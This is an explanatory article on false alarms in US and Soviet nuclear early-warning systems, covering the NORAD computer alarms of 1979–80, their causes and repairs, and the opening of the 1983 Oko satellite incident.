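# False Alarms in Automated Nuclear Early-Warning Systems

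## How missile warning works and why an alarm must be judged in minutes

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missile launches and reports them to the people who decide how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union began building such networks around 1960, as each side acquired missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. Early warning leaves time to move leaders to safety, get bombers off the ground and perhaps fire back.

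Both networks have also reported attacks that were not happening. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified US documents. Its users quickly realized the report was false. In 1979 and 1980 computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses whether North America is under attack, sent out false reports of Soviet missiles. A Soviet satellite system produced a similar alarm in 1983, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket apparently set off an alarm in Russia.

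A false alarm is a report of an attack, or a possible attack, when none is under way. The opposite failure is a missed detection, when the system fails to report a real attack. Missile warning is difficult mostly because the system must avoid both within minutes.

### The path of a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked at the time of the 1980 alarms. If the Soviet Union had launched intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from land and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) from the sea at the same moment, infrared satellites would have been the first to detect them, picking up the intense heat of their rocket motors shortly after launch. Their infrared signatures would then have been compared with those of earlier Soviet missiles.

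Radars would have detected the missiles next. A radar detects a missile by the radio signals it reflects, so it works even after the missile's motor has stopped burning. The PAVE PAWS radars, which covered the approaches to the east and west coasts, would have detected the SLBMs within minutes. Several minutes later, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would have detected the ICBMs, and another radar would have tracked them near the end of their flight.

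Four command posts received this data: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS fed all four directly. NORAD's computers also analysed the data on SLBMs and sent the results to the other three, so a duty officer at SAC could compare two separate displays of a submarine attack. The remaining sensors, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD. The other posts saw only what NORAD's computers passed on from them, so officers there could not check those warnings against the sensors.

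When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the four posts began a conference call. There were three levels:

- A *missile display conference* brought together the duty officers to evaluate what the sensors had picked up. Most were routine, and the posts held well over a thousand in 1979. The call ended when the commander of NORAD judged whether or not there was a threat to North America.
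- A *threat assessment conference* followed if the commander thought a threat possible. It added senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it could direct first steps to help the forces survive an attack.
- A *missile attack conference* brought in all the senior people, including the president. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

In 1980 the SAC duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack, before anyone had confirmed it. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape, and a crew that has started its engines can shut them down again.

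### Where the time goes

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, but the warning can be much shorter. According to the National Security Archive, the BMEWS radars alone gave about 15 minutes. The Defense Support Program's infrared satellites, which the United States deployed in the early 1970s, raised that to between 25 and 30 minutes. For a submarine launch just off the North American coast, the radars of the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes. Hart and Goldwater added that missiles from submarines could destroy much of the ground-based warning system, so the full system might stop working before the ICBMs that followed had landed.

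Launching missiles in response also takes up some of the available time. Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, calculated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. The National Security Archive (2019) published that figure in a second collection, on the history of rapid launch. Before the decision, the attack has to be confirmed. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that in most scenarios satellites and radars would both have reported a Russian attack on the American missile fields 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact.

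Subtracting seven from that leaves 13 to 18 minutes, which is a generous estimate. In that time, officials must hold the conference calls, find the president and explain the options, and the president must decide. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the president would have at most 12 of those minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser who took the telephone call about the 1979 alarm, believed the president had between three and seven.

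Russia has less time than the United States, mainly because of geography. Podvig's 2006 comparison put the flight time at about 15 minutes or less for missiles from American submarines close to Russian territory, and about 25 minutes for missiles from Russian submarines, which no longer patrolled near the American coast. Russian radars also stand closer to the targets they protect, so they detect incoming warheads later. Moscow might receive confirmation from two kinds of sensor 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or only 10 minutes before.

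### Launch on warning

The pressure to decide within minutes comes from launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on sensor reports of an attack before any warhead has landed. A government could instead wait half an hour, and if no warheads arrived, it would know the alarm was false.

American planners wanted this option because the Soviet Union knew where their land-based missile silos were. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. The argument became more persuasive around 1970, when officials feared that Soviet ICBMs carrying several accurate warheads each could soon destroy the Minuteman force in a single attack. Launch on warning seemed a cheap answer, since the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in 1970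 that the mere capability would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Podvig adds that a side able to launch its most exposed missiles in time has less reason to strike first for fear of losing them.

Launch on warning has drawn objections since it was first proposed, many of them from inside the government. A staff study from the Eisenhower years, included in the National Security Archive documents, pointed out that a commander can call back a bomber but not a missile. Paul Nitze, a hawkish arms negotiator, worried a great deal that Minuteman was vulnerable, but still called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A White House analyst reported in 1969 that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. In the autumn of 1979, William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, criticized the launch-under-attack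 option that the Pentagon had just added to its war plan. Odom thought that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would mostly hit silos the Soviet Union had already emptied.

Launch on warning stayed in the plan. Under President Reagan, official policy was not to rely on it irrevocably, but to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States might do it. This makes some sense, because doubt is enough for deterrence, but maintaining that doubt requires missiles, crews and procedures that can work at that speed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times.

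The argument for launching quickly also applies to only part of the arsenal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) argued that submarines at sea create no comparable pressure to fire on warning, because they are not vulnerable to attack in the way silos are. If the attack were real, a president who waited would lose many of the land-based missiles but could still retaliate.

Podvig argues that a false alarm is worse than other malfunctions because designers can anticipate most of the others. An attempt at an unauthorised launch, for instance, produces an abnormal sequence of events, and designers can build in blocks against it. A false warning starts the same sequence as a real attack. The computers, conference calls and launch procedures work as intended, under rules that favour a quick response, and leaders have only the warning system's own data to go on. The Carnegie Endowment (2015)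 calls a launch in response to an apparent attack the riskiest scenario because leaders must decide within minutes and may be reacting to a malfunction or a provocation.

### The Soviet chain

The Soviet Union faced the same problem with less time and poorer sensors, and it arranged its warning chain differently. The evidence is thinner, because almost no documents are open and much of what outsiders know comes from memoirs and interviews. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the chain as it stood in 1983. The satellites reported to a control centre at Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow. From there a warning went to the command post of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff. Each level could add its own assessment, although some alarms seem to have gone all the way up automatically.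 The duty officer at the General Staff would then set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

In peacetime the Soviet launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. These leaders first had to send a "preliminary command" from their terminals, later known as the Cheget briefcases, to open the channels for an order. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership gave any order to fire. Launch on warning was technically possible, but Soviet planners had considered it in the late 1960s and rejected it as the main option, partly because they expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike and partly because their radars' range was too short to make it workable.

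The Soviets also required less of their sensors. Their first warning satellites, the Oko system, watched the American ICBM fields at a grazing angle so that a rising missile would stand out against space. They could not detect a missile against the Earth, and they did not cover submarines at sea. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the practical requirement was to detect an attack large enough to threaten Soviet retaliation, so isolated launches could go undetected.

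### The systems in 2026

Russia has replaced its Oko satellites with newer ones, called EKS or Kupol. The *Early warning* page of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, an independent research project, lists six launches since 2015 and four satellites that may have been working in January 2026. Four should be enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require ten. The page also lists operational radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus.

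Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia or its allies as a ground for using nuclear weapons, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as a clear reference to launch on warning, though possibly one meant to keep an attacker guessing. The geography that made launch on warning unattractive to Soviet planners has not changed.

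The United States still pairs infrared satellites with ground radars, and a newer satellite system has taken over from the Defense Support Program. Podvig wrote in 2006 that only the United States and the Soviet Union had deployed full-scale early-warning systems. China has since built large warning radars and put infrared satellites into orbit, and the US Defense Department's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a move towards launch on warning.

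### Sensitivity and the second sensor

Senators Hart and Goldwater reported that phenomena in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface give satellites infrared indications similar to those of rocket motors. Someone therefore has to choose how closely a signal must resemble a missile before the system reports it. A loose criterion catches nearly every launch but also produces many false alarms. With a given sensor, tightening the criterion to reduce those alarms raises the chance of missing a missile that burns in an unfamiliar way or behind cloud. The senators called this balance "a continuing problem". The American system favoured sensitivity and relied on people to identify the false alarms, which is why missile display conferences were so frequent.

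A second sensor can help distinguish real attacks from false alarms if it works on different physics. Under a rule known as dual phenomenology, radar should confirm a warning from the infrared satellites, and the satellites should confirm a warning from radar. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it gives no radar echo. Radar can also pick up an echo from the moon, which has no plume for the satellites to detect.

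Some invented figures show how much requiring both satellites and radars to report an attack can reduce false alarms. Suppose each system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack in any given hour. If the errors are independent, both will occur in the same hour about once in a million hours. However, the requirement also causes more real attacks to be missed. If each system detects 95 per cent of real attacks, again independently, both will detect only about 90 per cent (0.95 × 0.95). Confirmation also takes time, because the radars cannot detect the missiles until they come into view.

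That calculation is valid only if the false alarms have nothing to do with each other. In the 1970s analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, assessing launch on warning for the US government, called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That may be fair for the sensors alone. But satellite and radar data pass through the same computers and lines, and a fault there can corrupt both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks wrong together. RAND has pointed out that dual phenomenology offers no protection against errors that arise outside the sensors, such as the faulty computer chip behind the 1980 alarms, or against events that look like a launch to both satellites and radar.

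### Three kinds of error

False alarms differ in what, if anything, was really in front of the sensors, and this largely determines which check can expose them.

Some false alarms are not triggered by any physical event outside the warning system. A chip fails, or test data leak into the live display, and the screens at a command post show missiles that no satellite or radar has detected. Officers can identify the error by checking what the sensors show. This takes very little time, provided they have a connection to the sensors that bypasses the faulty computer.

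In other cases, a sensor has responded correctly to something in nature, and the system has classified it as a launch. The Greenland radar in 1960, for example, received real echoes. Checking the computers doesn't help in such cases, because they may be working correctly. A sensor of another type can show whether the alarm is false, if one exists and if any real missiles would have flown far enough for it to detect them.

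The hardest case to judge is a real rocket that is not part of an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. American sensors detected them accurately, but the projected impact area of one looked unusual enough that officers convened a threat assessment conference. More sensors would only have confirmed that the missile was there. The officers needed to know where it was going and why it had been fired. To answer the second question, they had to look outside the warning system, to advance notices of launches, the other side's habits and the state of relations that week.

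## Checking a warning against the sensors: NORAD in 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and June 1980, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack that no satellite or radar had detected. Both alarms began inside NORAD's computers, and both times officers found the error by checking the sensor reports. The November displays looked like a plausible attack, but the June displays were close to gibberish.

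### 9 November 1979

The best account of the first alarm is a top-secret memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979), Brzezinski's military assistant, passed it on through him in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wanted to reassure the president, so his praise for the system deserves some caution, but the memo is specific about what happened and when.

The alarm began when a simulated attack, meant for testing, got onto the live warning display in Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado. As designed, the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched ballistic missiles on their way. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that these were false, so they started the alerting and checking procedures for a mass attack. At the National Military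 Command Center, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

Direct feeds from some of the sensors let officers at SAC and the NMCC notice, in less than 60 seconds, details that were inconsistent with a real mass attack. NORAD itself began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites and their communication links were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars were also working normally and had detected no SLBMs. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference judged the threat "spurious". Nobody convened a missile attack conference, the level that would have brought in the president.

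This evidence depended heavily on the sensors working, because a failed satellite or a broken link could leave a screen blank even during an attack. The officers knew that the satellites and radars were running and would have picked up 200 missiles.

The display gave them less help. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as showing the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same display appeared at several posts at once, so it did not look like a local fault, but the displays matched only because the same computer system was feeding them all.

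The National Security Archive later published more documents under a headline with different figures. According to the headline, screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The last part cannot be right as worded, and most likely a "no" is missing before "attack". Brown told Carter that the officers had found the threat false by then, and no missile attack conference took place. NORAD officers also told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start.

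The missile counts and durations are easier to reconcile. Brown counted only SLBMs, and an all-out attack would also include ICBMs, so both 200 and 1,400 could be correct. The six minutes are the time until the conference's finding, and the eight minutes are the time until NORAD's conclusion, which may explain the difference.

### What took off and what did not

NORAD put its interceptors on alert, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off. It left Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, without the president or the secretary of defense.

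Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any US nuclear force. Some later accounts describe a much stronger response. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), for example, reports that American bombers and missiles were put on "full alert". Brown's version seems more reliable, since Carter could have checked it with the commanders. It is also compatible with the report in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that underground Minuteman missile control centres received a preliminary warning of a massive attack, because a missile crew can receive a warning without being ordered to act on it.

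Still, the fighters and the command aircraft took off in response to a false computer warning of an attack. Brown counted both launches among the mistakes and told Carter that the Pentagon was revising the procedures that had led to them.

### How test data reached the live display

NORAD was using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test its new computer system, 427M, and the simulated data "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The data may well have been on a tape, but the story implies a specific mistake by a specific person, and NORAD never identified either.

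A review board, modelled on those that investigate aircraft accidents, worked for four months and ran its last test in February 1980. James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, then wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the exact failure, which involved a device called the Message Generator Recorder (Hartinger 1980). The cause might have been human error, computer error or both. The White House had already found the Pentagon's account hard to follow. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called Brown's memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" in a note published in *National Security Policy*, a State Department volume of Carter administration papers.

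Because nobody knew how the test data had reached the warning system, the only dependable remedy was to stop testing on that system. Better training might have been enough if an operator had simply picked up the wrong tape. When Hart visited and asked why engineers were testing software on the live computers, officers told him that NORAD had already recognized the problem and requested a separate machine. Their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

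In his memo to Carter, Brown wrote that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with everyone concerned. Four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, a computer at a PAVE PAWS radar undergoing tests on the west coast treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed an incorrect instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as genuine.

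Neither case led to any military reaction. For the second test, NORAD had told all users 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights to show that a test was under way, and kept an open voice line to the other posts. The test data still reached the live system, so Brown had been too confident. But because of these precautions, the people looking at the data knew at once that it came from a test.

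### Brezhnev's protest

The American press reported the November alarm within days. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Vance (1979) sent the text to Carter. Brezhnev was willing to accept that the error had been unforeseen, but called it "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He said there should be no errors in such matters, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was more disturbed by reports that no one had told the president or the secretary of defense, because the world could then be on the brink of catastrophe without American leaders knowing.

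Brezhnev was right at least that Carter had not been told of the alarm immediately. Carter wrote on his copy of Brown's memo that it "was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately".

The administration argued about how to reply. NATO was to decide in December whether to station new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, saw the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign to prevent the deployment. He wanted a sharp answer, but Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed in a State Department (1979) memo. Shulman asked whether Americans wouldn't also be concerned if a false alert in the Soviet Union had sent a dozen planes into the air. He added that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

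Odom's side won, and on 4 December a fairly junior official handed the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that their concern had been "profound and natural". Odom and Shulman may both have been right about Soviet motives, since a government can be frightened by an incident and also see a use for it.

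Several days earlier, the State Department had described the alarm to the NATO allies in a cable, *TNF* (1979). The cable stressed that human judgment could override a malfunction, and it attributed the fighters' take-off to "an alert prior to that time". The political scientist Scott Sagan read this as a claim that an earlier, separate alert had launched them, which would be false. The phrase might also mean only that they took off before the six minutes were up.

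### June 1980

The second series of alarms began on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the reserve command post in Maryland showed a different number. Hardly anyone noticed, and the alarm ended before anyone could react. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter about this incident and the two longer ones that followed.

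The 3 June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The sequence below combines Brown's account with Hart and Goldwater's.

| Time after first display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two SLBMs at SAC, nothing at the other posts | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 18 seconds | More SLBMs at SAC; the count soon reached 200 | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines, less than two minutes into the alarm |
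| A few minutes | SAC's display cleared | SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 6 minutes | 2,020 ICBMs at SAC | The posts tried to find the source of the data |
| 12 minutes | 200 SLBMs at the NMCC, then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly all landed | The NMCC convened a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 minutes | | The NMCC ended the threat assessment conference; SAC ended its alert a minute later |

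By the time of the threat assessment conference, staff at every post were convinced that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the NMCC duty officer convened it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggered precautions, including preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. As a result, the aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

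The Atlantic Command also incorrectly reported indications of SLBMs a few minutes before the conference call ended, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980).

The emergency command aircraft at Andrews, which had taken off in November, got only as far as the runway. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown after Carter had read it, the crew automatically began preparing for an emergency launch. By the time they had taxied into position, the SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's screens, and the watch officer told them to wait. NORAD did not launch any fighters this time.

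The false warning recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs and the reserve post's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to start their engines for the second time in four days. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the NMCC kept the matter at the lowest level of conference. The SAC alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD had been running its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce and locate the fault. It had also installed software to catch any repetition, but the software did not detect the new error in time.

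Officials outside the Pentagon did not always get these details. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that each alarm had lasted about three minutes. Officers may have needed roughly that long to become confident that the data were false, but the incident of 3 June took ten times as long to clear up.

### How the officers knew

Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force personnel and found that three observations had shown the June alarms to be false. The sensors had not detected any missiles. The displays did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce. And staff at different command posts were seeing different things.

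Only the first of these would have helped much in November. The simulated attack followed a logical sequence because its designers had written it that way, and the posts received the same picture because the error entered the system before NORAD's computers sent it out. Implausible or inconsistent displays are good evidence of a fault, but the absence of these signs is poor evidence that an attack is real.

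In June, however, SAC could not check all the sensors itself. The warning of 2,020 ICBMs on its screen supposedly came from the BMEWS radars, which reported only to NORAD. SAC's officers could see that the infrared satellites had not detected 2,020 rocket motors, but they had to telephone NORAD to check the other sensors. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. SAC nevertheless started its aircraft engines, as its standing instructions required.

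### The chip and the message

Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a communications device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously so that each post could tell that its line was working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the circuit failed, it replaced some zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the message and for different recipients, which produced counts such as 2, 200, 220 and 2,020.

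NORAD's own display received data by another route and never showed a false missile, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending out. When SAC called on 3 June to ask about the SLBMs, the NORAD officers saw none on their display and could not see that their equipment was transmitting false data.

Several laboratories examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins, an early suspicion. Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip itself was at fault. But Brown reported to Carter in July that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests", and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The fault had recurred in the working system on 6 June, so the later tests may not have reproduced the conditions that caused it. The random 2s point strongly to a hardware fault at that stage. The chip is a likely cause, though less certain than newspaper stories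 about a 46-cent part suggested.

The design of the message was a more serious weakness than the chip's failure, because it let a single wrong digit turn a line test into a report of an attack. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might produce a false piece of data two or three times a year, although NORAD had not kept records of such errors before June. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, attributed the June alarms to insufficient software checks of outgoing messages.

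Both alarms also came from 427M, a computer system whose development had gone badly. NORAD began planning it in the 1960s and expected to have it working in 1976. In 1981 it was still unfinished and had grown to 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO found that eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had shared the work, and that only one of those offices was at NORAD. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had also made NORAD use standard military computers that were not built to process data in real time.

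Hart and Goldwater thought federal purchasing rules were part of the trouble, because the Pentagon had to buy missile-warning computers under the same procedures as payroll machines. GAO disagreed. It could not connect any law or purchasing rule to the alarms, and attributed the delays to divided management and the order to use standard equipment. Its evidence is fairly persuasive, because purchasing took the usual 34 months and the long delays came afterwards.

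### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later headed the CIA. As Gates tells it, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and make sure that SAC's planes were taking off. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

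Gates blamed a military exercise tape, so writers have usually dated the call to 9 November 1979, as the National Security Archive did in 2012. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dated it to 3 June 1980, but an almost identical article that Inter Press Service had published shortly before puts it in November.

The June date fits the three calls around 3 a.m. better. The alarm of 3 June began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, which leaves enough time for them, while the November alarm was over in six to eight minutes. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report from the time, describes the November alarm only as happening in the "morning", which does not settle which date is right.

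The number 2,200 is a stronger clue because a circuit that changes zeros to 2s can produce it, and it resembles the 220 and 2,020 that appeared on the screens in June. No document on the November alarm gives a similar figure. Odom listened to the conference on 3 June and wrote, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." Brzezinski's question about SAC's planes also makes more sense on a night when SAC had crews in their bombers with the engines running.

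The account of a call in the night has some difficulties. The exercise tape was involved in the November 1979 alarm, not the June 1980 one. *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), sent to Carter the day after the June alarm, reports what the Pentagon knew about its cause but doesn't mention a night call. The account may also include details misremembered from a third incident. On 3 October 1979, the NMCC telephoned Odom at four in the morning about a single SLBM off Oregon, as he reported that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). This was also a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

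The 3 June date is probable but not certain. The more dramatic details, including the one minute to spare, depend on what Brzezinski told Gates, who published it in 1996. They are weak evidence of how close either alarm came to reaching the president.

### The repairs

In June, Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". His first remedy was to bypass the faulty equipment. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and the command posts kept a voice line permanently open between them so that they could identify false displays. Hart and Goldwater and GAO describe the more lasting repairs, which addressed particular errors.

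| Repair | The error it addresses |
|---|---|
| A separate, off-site test facility costing $16 million | Engineers tested software on the live system, and test data reached the live display |
| Checks that follow each message from input to transmission | A faulty part could change a message after the computers had analysed the data |
| A screen at NORAD showing outgoing messages, which the commander must release if they contain a warning | NORAD could not see what it was telling the other posts |
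| A new format for line-test messages, with no space for missile numbers | A line test was a blank attack warning, so one wrong digit made it an alarm |
| A rule that SAC should normally compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting crews | SAC alerted its crews on any indication of attack |

The message checks included a cyclic redundancy check, a standard method of detecting corrupted data. The sending computer performs a calculation on the digits of the message and attaches the result. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the message changed along the way. The check would very probably have caught a 2 that replaced a 0 after the sending computer did its calculation.

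The check would not have stopped the November alarm, because the simulated attack entered the system before the stage being checked. It would have confirmed that NORAD was accurately transmitting false data. The test facility would not have prevented the chip failure in June. Each repair prevents one kind of false alarm, and Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert".

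The new message format is probably the most robust of the June repairs, because a line test with no field for missile numbers cannot easily turn into an attack report, whichever component fails. The software that NORAD installed after 3 June was designed to recognize a known error, and it missed a close variant three days later. The new format was also very cheap compared with the $16 million test facility, although NORAD needed that facility anyway to finish developing the 427M system.

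The new rule delayed SAC's response slightly to reduce false starts. Budura recorded that SAC would now wait for NORAD to express some confidence in its system or for data directly from the sensors. This check would use little of the bombers' escape time, since officers in November and June had needed only a minute or so to see that the sensors were detecting no missiles. The trade-off would be different if the direct feeds were down, and Hart and Goldwater noted that the rule applied only "under most conditions".

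Some of the procedural changes are still secret. The Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alerts* (1980) records a conference call on 13 June that made sure all the commands understood the new warning rules. The US government declassified the memo in January 2025 but withheld the passage that sets out the rules.

Odom doubted that the military would examine itself thoroughly. In June he urged an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone" (Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*). Brown preferred to appoint a task force of computer experts and, as he told Carter, to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Much of what the public learned came from the two congressional reports.

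### A checking procedure

The two cases suggest checking a warning against the sensors first. This check can expose errors that arise in computers and communications. If a working satellite or radar is reporting missiles, officers will have to go on to other questions.

1. **Look at the sensors by a route that avoids the computer giving the alarm.** This check worked in both November and June, and took about a minute.
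2. **Confirm that the silent sensors are working.** Otherwise their silence is worthless.
3. **Ask the post that receives the missing data.** An open voice line saves time, but the person at the other end should report what the sensors show, since NORAD's own screen was correct in June while its outgoing messages were false.
4. **Ask whether anyone is running a test.** This is quickest if the testers have told everyone beforehand, as they had on 6 March 1980.
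5. **Compare the posts' displays and see whether the attack makes sense.** Counts that jump about, or 220 missiles that have landed without an explosion, indicate a fault. Agreement between screens that share a computer should count for very little.
6. **Keep watching for a real attack.** Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy tracing stray data might mishandle a genuine warning that came in behind it. Finding a fault shows that one report was false, and the next one still needs checking.

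## Judging a warning from one kind of sensor: the Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. Over the next few minutes it reported four more. The checks that had exposed NORAD's false alarms were of little use, because this alarm started at the sensor, which had probably picked up real light, and no working Soviet radar could have detected a missile so soon after launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the satellite control centre at Serpukhov-15 that night, had to judge the alarm mostly by whether it made sense.

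### How Oko looked for missiles

Each Oko satellite circled the Earth twice a day in an elongated orbit, at altitudes from about 600 to nearly 40,000 kilometres, so that it could view the American missile fields against dark space. Podvig calculated that a satellite could detect a missile against space only while it was within about 12 degrees of the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out. That gave each satellite about six useful hours a day, so the Soviet Union needed at least four of them to keep a continuous watch.

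The usual explanation for this arrangement is that Soviet industry could not yet build infrared sensors and computers good enough to pick out a missile against the bright Earth. Podvig accepts this but thinks other reasons mattered about as much. The system only had to detect ICBMs leaving American territory, and the side view was enough for that. A satellite in a fixed position high above the equator, close to America, could have viewed the missile fields from above, but it would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet soil. The early satellites also lasted less than two years on average, so the more expensive launch into a fixed position was poor value.

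The side view should also have kept out most reflected sunlight, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Infrared light from the ground or a low cloud has to cross a long stretch of air to reach a satellite near the horizon, and the air absorbs much of it.

The designers still expected some trouble from the sun. The full system was to have nine satellites in separate orbits. Podvig thinks the main purpose was to let several watch the same missile fields at once, so that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would not blind them all at the same time. In 1983, sunlight seems to have caused a different problem by producing a signal that resembled a missile's.

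The full system was also not yet in place. Forden and colleagues write that nine satellites were taking turns that night, but Podvig's later list of launches and failures implies that only seven were working. The Soviet Union first had nine working satellites in these orbits in June 1987.

### Sunlight on high clouds

Forden and colleagues reconstructed what probably happened. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was on watch, near the top of its orbit. Its line of sight passed above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the centre of a large field of Minuteman missiles. Any high clouds over Malmstrom would have been above most of the air that normally absorbed reflected sunlight. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted more like mirrors. Each bright patch would then have resembled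 the hot gas behind a rocket in the sensor's data, and the computer would have counted another launch each time the sun caught another cloud.

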